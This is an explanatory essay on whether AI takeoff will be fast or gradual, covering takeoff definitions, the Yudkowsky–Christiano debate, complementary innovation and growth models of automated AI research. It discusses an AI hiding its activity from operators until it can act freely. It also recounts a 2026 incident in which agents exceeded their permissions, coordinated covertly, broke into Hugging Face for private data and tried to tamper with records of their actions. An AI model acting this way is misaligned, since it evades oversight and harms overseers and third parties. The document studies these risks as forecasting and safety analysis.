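# Fast or gradual AI takeoff, and the role of complementary innovation

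## What AI takeoff and complementary innovation mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and the resulting change in the world. Some researchers expect it to take months or a few years, because AI systems that can do research will help build their own successors. Others expect it to take decades, because steam, electricity and computers each transformed economies only after people had built infrastructure, reorganised firms and made further discoveries around them.

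### Two definitions of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He measures from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence, which he defines as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in Barnett 2020, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). The duration matters because a takeoff lasting decades gives governments time to respond and engineers time to test each somewhat stronger system before they build the next, while one lasting an afternoon leaves no time for either.

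In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise, it is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be the fastest worldwide growth on record.

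A fast takeoff requires an even sharper acceleration. The research group AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any doubling that came at least four times faster than every doubling before it. The clearest case was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000. There was probably an earlier case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. According to figures in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, the time world output took to double fell from 539 years around 1500 to 223 by 1820, 83 by 1870 and 33 by 1913. Each step cut the doubling time by a factor of between two and three, less than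 the factor of four that a fast takeoff would need.

### Fast, sudden and discontinuous

"Fast" describes how long a takeoff lasts, which doesn't determine its shape. A takeoff is "sudden" if the preceding years looked ordinary. "Discontinuous" has a narrower technical sense, which Barnett takes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A discontinuity is a single advance that lands well above the existing trend, and its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if scores on a test have risen by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

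Growth can be continuous and still very fast. A quantity that doubles every month multiplies about 4,000-fold in a year. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. He was describing Davidson's forecast that AI will progress continuously from being able to do 20 percent of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it in about three years.

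Whether something counts as a discontinuity also depends on which trend a forecaster extrapolates. Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. A forecaster extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth, even though no single invention accounted for the difference.

The date takeoff begins is separate from its speed. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that newcomers take "slow" to mean "a long way off". A smooth takeoff may well come earlier than a sharp one, because weaker AI systems would already be speeding up AI research. A takeoff could also be both late and sharp. One commenter imagined that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> computing operations to train,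 and superintelligence 10<sup>34</sup>. Both might be far in the future, but the second needs only about three times as much computation as the first, so they could arrive a year apart.

### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

Bostrom defines takeoff by what machines can do, and Christiano by what happens to the economy. Davidson separates the two, which makes much of the dispute easier to follow. Capability takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human level to far beyond it at most intellectual work. Economic takeoff is a large and lasting AI-driven rise in the growth rate of output.

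Davidson measures capability takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI "could readily" automate a task when doing so would be profitable and organisations could manage it within a year if they made it a priority, even if none has done so. He measures economic takeoff as the time annual output growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent. He thinks economic takeoff probably matters more and is harder to forecast, because regulation, equipment shortages and caution all affect it.

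The two takeoffs can combine in four ways.

AI models may improve quickly and also spread quickly through the economy. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel that he sees one fast exponential in the models' capability and a second, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, because of everyday obstacles such as legal review, security permissions and old software that somebody has to rewrite.

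Capability may instead rise quickly while the economy changes slowly. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and deployment has its own obstacles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of sudden takeoff, expected economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On that view, output gives no warning, which is one reason some researchers object to using it to measure takeoff.

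The capabilities of steam and electricity grew gradually, and so did their economic effects. If AI follows the same pattern, the result could be what Barnett calls "no takeoff", in which economic growth never reaches a very high rate, perhaps 30 percent a year. Machines could still eventually surpass people in that case.

The remaining combination is steady progress in AI with a sudden economic effect. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a part of the economy that starts small can grow rapidly for years before it noticeably affects the total. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI systems produce a little over 1, and AI output triples every year. If total output is the sum of the two, it runs 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but the economy grows by about 2 percent in the first year and by 100 percent in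 the fifth.

Christiano used this model in a reply to the post, and it falls almost exactly on his boundary between slow and fast takeoff. In the four years before the one-year doubling, output grows from 101 to 200. Any ordinary growth in what people produce would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. He had once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent, but by the time of the reply he had raised it to 40 to 50 percent, with nearly all of that in scenarios close to the boundary. He also doubted that the two outputs simply add, because people and AI systems working together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI should therefore raise total output sooner than the model predicts. Another commenter thought this extra output was small enough to ignore, but said that changing their mind about it would lead them to consider a slow takeoff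 likely.

### General-purpose technologies and what they need

The case for delay comes from the history of a particular class of inventions. A general-purpose technology, in the plain definition of Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. The economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw set stricter conditions, which David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list:

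1. people can go on improving and refining the technology for a long time;
2. it serves many different purposes;
3. it can go into many kinds of product and many ways of making things;
4. it and other technologies, existing or still to come, make one another much more useful.

The list of general-purpose technologies includes steam, electricity, railways, lasers and the internet, as well as the factory system, which is a way of organizing production rather than a machine. David and Wright worry that the concept is being applied too broadly, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They would treat some of the entries as branches of deeper breakthroughs.

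The fourth condition produces delay. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named it "innovational complementarities" in 1995, meaning that an advance in the general-purpose technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. A better microchip, for example, makes it worthwhile for a company to design a better hearing aid, but deaf people benefit little until the company has done so. Similarly, the electric motor saved factories some energy, but it did more once engineers had redesigned the factories to suit it. A complementary innovation is any further invention, investment or change of organisation that a new technology needs before it has its full effect. These innovations amplify the technology's effects in the long run, but the need to wait for them limits its effects at the start.

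Some complements are infrastructure, such as the charging stations that make electric cars practical for long journeys. Others are institutions, meaning laws, professional rules and the ways organisations run themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of failing to modernise it are enormous and well known. Better equipment alone does not solve that problem. A third kind is science. Computers could improve weather forecasts only because meteorologists had equations for the atmosphere that a machine could solve, and enough measurements to start from.

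Kishtainy thinks AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and a new "method of invention". The second role complicates the historical comparison, because AI might help produce some of the complementary innovations it depends on.

Economists usually divide the life of a technology into invention, application (which many call innovation) and diffusion. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, somebody creates a new language model, somebody builds a legal research tool on it, and then law firms have to adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan, in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, splits diffusion in two and gives each stage its own measure and speed limits.

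| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmark scores | Researchers herding into the same approach |
| Application | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
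| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The stages also feed back into one another. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it could from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also means the product improves more slowly. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

### Three quantities from economics

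Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. Suppose that in one year a country's capital grows by 4 percent and its hours of work by 1 percent, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Combined inputs then grew by 4 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 2 percent. If output grew by 3 percent, TFP grew by about 1 percent. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and organisation, as well as any errors in the data. TFP growth can change a lot. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it was less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

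An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. If 1 percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. Above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below one, the shortage holds output back. Take an elasticity of 0.5 and two equally important inputs, capital *K* and cognitive labour *L*. Output is then

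*Y* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*).

With one unit each of cognitive labour and capital, output is 1. Ten units of cognitive labour raise it to 1.82 and a thousand to 1.998, but no amount will bring it to 2 unless capital also grows. Davidson's model has a similar ceiling. Unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. The ceiling rises as capital grows or technology improves, so its importance depends on how quickly AI could add to both.

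### AI in December 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. More than a billion people use it. But world output is still growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year needed to double it in four years.

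## The argument for a sudden takeoff and the case for a gradual one

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for an AI takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, recursive self-improvement.

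### Good's argument, step by step

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in premises, so that a critic has to say which one fails. In simplified form it runs:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual task, so this machine can design a better one than people could.
3. The same holds for every later machine, because a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.
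4. Nothing stops the machines from using that ability, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban.

Therefore, machines far more intelligent than any person will follow.

Chalmers thinks critics should target the claim about proportionate gains, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds and each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above human level.

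Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person's work led to nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is no guide to the fiftieth round of improvement. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was small.

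In most fields, research gets harder over time. Thorstad's examples include medicine, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. In 1960, when world population was growing faster and faster, a well-known model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026.

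These examples weaken Good's argument without refuting it. Human researchers did all of that work, and their numbers grow slowly. If better AI means many more AI researchers, or much better ones, their output could grow faster than the problems get harder, and progress would still accelerate. The proportionality thesis is a claim about which of these two grows faster, and general reasoning can't establish which one does.

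The premises also don't specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' working time. Once AI systems running on those computers do the designing, the next doubling would take two years, the one after that one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. The calculation counts only design time and leaves out any time spent waiting for factories. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

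### Why Yudkowsky expects a jump

Yudkowsky's later case relies on thresholds at which a small change in a design greatly changes what it does. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, he compares recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits causes, on average, some number of further splits. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 rounds less than a hundredth of one percent of it remains. If the number is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same period, even though the two reactors would look almost identical on paper. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to cross a similar threshold, where each improvement goes from leading to slightly less than one further improvement to slightly more than one.

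He also sees thresholds in the AI's surroundings. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. If a small gain in ability let it hide everything, it would be free to act, and its behaviour would change completely.

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from biology. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and share most of their design, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. Natural selection favoured skill in things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting brain could also handle metallurgy and reactor physics, which it was never selected for. He concludes that a small modification to a mind can enormously widen what it can do, and that AI developers could come across such a modification too.

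Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts a timescale on this analogy, though he admits it is forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year.

The jump might also depend on a key insight that weaker systems lack. Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none that flew 80 percent slower. No cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, contained little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. In each case, one could look back and find precursors that had most of the technology but nowhere near a proportionate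 effect.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that past rates of progress would hold once AI does the research. Minds running a million times faster than human ones would experience the equivalent of the years between Socrates and Turing in about 21 hours. He finds it absurd to think they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of computer chips. Alexander quotes this passage and accepts the point, but adds that at such speeds inputs other than thought would limit the speed of progress.

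### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The weaker system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the stronger one.

Competition strengthens the case for a gradual takeoff. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform it. When many well-funded teams are looking for such opportunities, one of them soon acts.

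Christiano explains AlphaGo in the same way. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory took an interest, so easy gains remained. He expects far fewer easy gains in a field where companies already spend billions. When he and Yudkowsky resumed the argument six days later (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump.

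He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for science, so natural selection could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and will take such improvements as soon as they find them. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products for years without thinking to open a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but few companies would make that mistake.

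Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't matter what natural selection was favouring. It produced a small change with enormous consequences, so such changes exist. He is right about that, but a sudden takeoff also requires developers to reach such a change before they have built and sold less general systems useful enough to transform the economy. The comparison with apes can't show that this would happen, because no one was profiting from the intermediate stages.

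Christiano's argument is weaker on recursive self-improvement. He says AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts the order but asks why the gap should be five years rather than five days, a question that continuity alone doesn't settle.

In 2021 Christiano gave a better answer, based on comparing speeds. If AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, it will be about equal to the human contribution when it overtakes it. AI would then still need something like a year to become twice as useful, because that is roughly the pace of human researchers. AI could already be doubling its ability every few seconds when it takes over research only if it had skipped the whole period in which it was about as fast as people. He allows one route to a sudden takeoff here, in which people refuse to use AI in AI research for a long time and then change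 their minds.

He also concedes that nuclear weapons are a major exception to the rule that worse versions come first. Physicists had strong reasons to expect that jump, and he says he would be persuaded by arguments about AI that were nearly as good.

If Christiano is right, a "slow" takeoff brings large effects earlier than a sudden one. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a gradual takeoff, weaker AI would already have pushed economic growth to unprecedented rates in the late 2030s, whereas before a sudden takeoff, 2039 could look like an ordinary year. Yudkowsky called this description disingenuous, because people who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, which puts the large effects further from the present. They disagree partly because Christiano counts back from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky counts forward from today.

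The two views also call for different preparations. Alexander argues that if takeoff is gradual, many governments and companies will shape the result, and people worried about AI should build the capacity to influence them. If it is sudden, safety methods must be ready in advance, and whoever has the first system will control what happens.

### The 2021 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued these points directly in a chat on 14 September 2021. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by his own output test, about a one-in-three chance. Christiano later raised that estimate, but put the chance of the most abrupt scenarios below 10 percent. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but he considered it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling of world output would come first.

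They also described what they expected to see along the way.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Steady improvement. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, might start below $10 million a year in revenue and double annually | No firm expectation. Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would greatly surprise him |
| AI research | AI automates it gradually, and successive doublings of the field's speed take less and less time | AI doing all of it sounds like something that happens after the end of the world |
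| Investment | Rises towards trillions of dollars | Rises rapidly only if AI can earn huge profits without regulators blocking them |
| World output | Very likely to grow 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe | Stays on trend until the world abruptly ends |
| The decisive system | Closely resembles systems that already earn trillions | May be a strange prototype with no profitable predecessor |

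Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their differences into bets. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view implied extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual beforehand, so no ordinary event could count against it. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims were about the late stages and that the earlier period would be turbulent. They considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a year, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only after the world had ended.

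Christiano had assumed that anyone who expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere should also expect hugely profitable products to do the same. Yudkowsky did not expect such products, because he thought regulation and institutional inertia would hold them back. Christiano said this was the main way the conversation had changed his understanding of Yudkowsky's view.

### Is economic output the right measure?

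Yudkowsky also objects to measuring takeoff by economic output because of that belief about regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. A company might also have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the same technology ended the world. In his view, output would show a takeoff only if AI became powerful enough to get around such obstacles, and by then it would be too late to respond.

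Regulation is only one reason for the objection. New AI abilities usually appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. Replacing millions of workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are, but a political faction or an army might need only one brilliant system, even at a million dollars a day. Raising world output also requires new factories, power supplies and products, which take years to build. A government or company might also keep its best systems for its own use. In any of these cases, people could lose control over the outcome before anything unusual appeared in economic statistics.

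European colonial expansion is the usual historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, although the Industrial Revolution had not begun and world output had barely started to accelerate. But growth had already picked up in some of the leading countries, which weakens the parallel. Estimates from the Maddison Project, a database of historical output and population, show that Britain's population rose from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, growing nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. Output in the most advanced countries may therefore give a warning even when world output does not.

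Gradualists reply that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff is also predicting that weaker AI will not transform the world first, as a post in *paulfchristiano's shortform* argues. If weaker systems add trillions of dollars in value first, the takeoff is slow, whatever happens afterwards.

Christiano also doubts that regulators in every country would block all the improvements AI could make to factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers. AI could affect total economic output without reaching every household. He imagined Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20 percent of the American economy, mostly by building computers and automating research.

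This reply works better against the claim that output will stay flat than against the claim that it will lag behind AI capability. Even if Christiano is right about the eventual growth, the decisive capability could arrive before it. He also suggested more direct measures, such as how quickly the computation needed for a given task is falling and whether AI has doubled the overall speed of AI research. These can track a takeoff in capability before economic growth accelerates.

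### The fast view in 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case for a fast takeoff in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Tom Davidson. This paper is the warning from leading AI scientists that Olson (2026) reported on 28 September in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

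The argument for a sudden takeoff applies I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to software. As AI systems take over more of AI research, they produce better software. This lets the same computers run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which improve the software again. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but an improved AI system can resume research almost at once.

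Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce by simple division. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

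If research effort kept producing results as it has in the past, and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The paper lists four possible obstacles: ideas may become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more. According to the paper, the evidence on these obstacles is mixed, and the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

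This argument reaches a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's, but it does not depend on a missing insight or a leap like the one from apes to humans. In the calculation behind it, progress speeds up smoothly, with each doubling of software quality taking about three quarters as long as the one before. Christiano described a similar pattern in 2021, when he imagined AI research doubling in speed, then doubling again after six months and again after three. Even smooth progress can become too fast for governments to keep up with. Chan and colleagues therefore want officials to prepare by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, developing ways to slow or pause that work, and writing emergency plans.

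The paper makes more cautious claims about the wider world. It says that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. It argues mainly for a fast capability takeoff, and a fast economic takeoff would need further argument.

### How the predictions have fared

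Early predictions got the timing wrong. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 essay that the intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, would happen by 2021.

Events since the 2021 exchange have mostly favoured Christiano's account of the lead-up to takeoff. AI coding assistants became useful in stages, and AI is taking over AI research the same way. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Yudkowsky had thought it quite possible that the decisive system would arrive before any predecessor had automated large parts of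 AI research, which now looks unlikely. Investment has also surged, as Christiano expected, and AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

Christiano was less reliable on the details. Ten million dollars doubling every year from 2021 would have reached only $320 million by 2026, which seems too low given that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Yudkowsky's refusal to rule out a massive leap looks sensible by comparison. Christiano also predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Instead, it became the world's most valuable company in 2024.

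World output has so far stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky expected. This is only weak evidence for his view, because Christiano expected a year of 10 percent growth to come late in the process, and that year may still come.

An incident in 2026 counts against Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would do nothing suspicious until it could hide completely, at least for systems like those involved. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The agents did this even though they could not hide their actions. However, investigators would have no record of an AI that was waiting until it could hide.

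## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

Once AI does AI research, the research will accelerate if the output of the automated researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Economists wrote an equation for this relationship decades ago, for technology in general. Applied to AI, the equation reduces Good's argument to a comparison of two numbers.

### The equation and its threshold

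The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>.

*A* is the level of technology and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. For AI, *A* usually means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols decide the outcome:

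- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes how well research divides among many people. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more each past improvement slows the next.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as *A* rises, so companies that want steady growth have to keep hiring.

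Now let AI do all the research. The number of automated researchers that a company can run is its computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting that into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>.

The growth rate is now proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce speeds up progress by a factor of 2<sup>λ</sup>, and the harder problems slow it down by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

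Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes 12 months. The later ones then run as follows.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on *A* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

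Chan and colleagues based their warning on a calculation in which each doubling took about three quarters as long as the one before. That corresponds to λ exceeding β by about 0.4 in this equation.

Papers on this subject define *r* in two ways. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, and others use it for the ratio λ/β. In the first column of the table the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5; in the last they are 0.8 and 0.67. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But the same value of *r* implies a different strength of acceleration under each definition. With β at 0.4, for example, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.08.

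The ratio λ/β is the easier of the two to estimate. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, the ratio is 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, and the range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. All of these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research, so they are weak evidence about whether λ and β would keep the same values if machines did the research.

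The threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation, but the length of the takeoff depends just as much on how fast progress is at the start. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, quotes a rough calculation by Davidson. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposed that it would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI could do the research. But a tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI could run 100 million copies of it, so the first doubling would take about a month.

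If the first doubling takes one month instead of twelve, all the times in the table shrink by a factor of twelve. Even in the last column, where progress keeps slowing, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 20 months. A capability takeoff could therefore be fast without passing the threshold.

Davidson's division overstates the speedup because 100 million workers would get in one another's way more than 20,000 do. With λ at 0.6, 5,000 times as many researchers speed up progress only about 166-fold.

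Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence, because the automated researchers become more numerous but not smarter. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. Nobody has yet produced a good model of that, partly because there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

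### Infinity and the length of each round

Taken literally, the accelerating case implies that *A* becomes infinite in a finite time. If the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, the whole infinite series takes 93 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers use the curve as an approximation that will fail at some point, just as exponential growth describes a population well until it runs out of room.

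He shows that whether *A* reaches infinity depends partly on the form of the equation. In equations that raise *A* to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by some date. Other equations let *A* overtake any exponential while staying finite at every date. For example, if d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate is the logarithm of *A*, so it keeps rising. *A* then squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

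One can tell the cases apart by adding up the time each small increase takes. If the total time to reach infinity is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it rises without limit. For *A* log *A*, the total is infinite, so the curve has no asymptote. That equation would hold if each automated researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the research population, perhaps because researchers learn from each other. Ord considers the *A* log *A* case by itself a narrow possibility.

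In the equations so far, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, somebody has to design a new model, train it and test it before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. His more important result is a proof that *A* can have a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each round takes half as long as the one before. If the first round takes 12 months, all the rounds together (12 + 6 + 3 + ...) take 24 months, and *A* grows without limit in that time even if each round adds only a fixed amount. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a similar calculation in 1985.

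If every round takes six months, only four fit into two years, however large the gain from each. If *A* starts at 10 and each round squares it, *A* reaches 10<sup>16</sup> after two years, which is enormous but still finite.

The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months, the rounds last 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, approaching zero. But the first hundred take more than five years, the first thousand take about seven and a half, and the total grows without limit. *A* would never reach infinity on this schedule, however much each round added.

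Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Some loops in AI development are short. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains soon run out. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Faster AI could shorten each loop, but probably only down to some minimum. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, also warns that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next.

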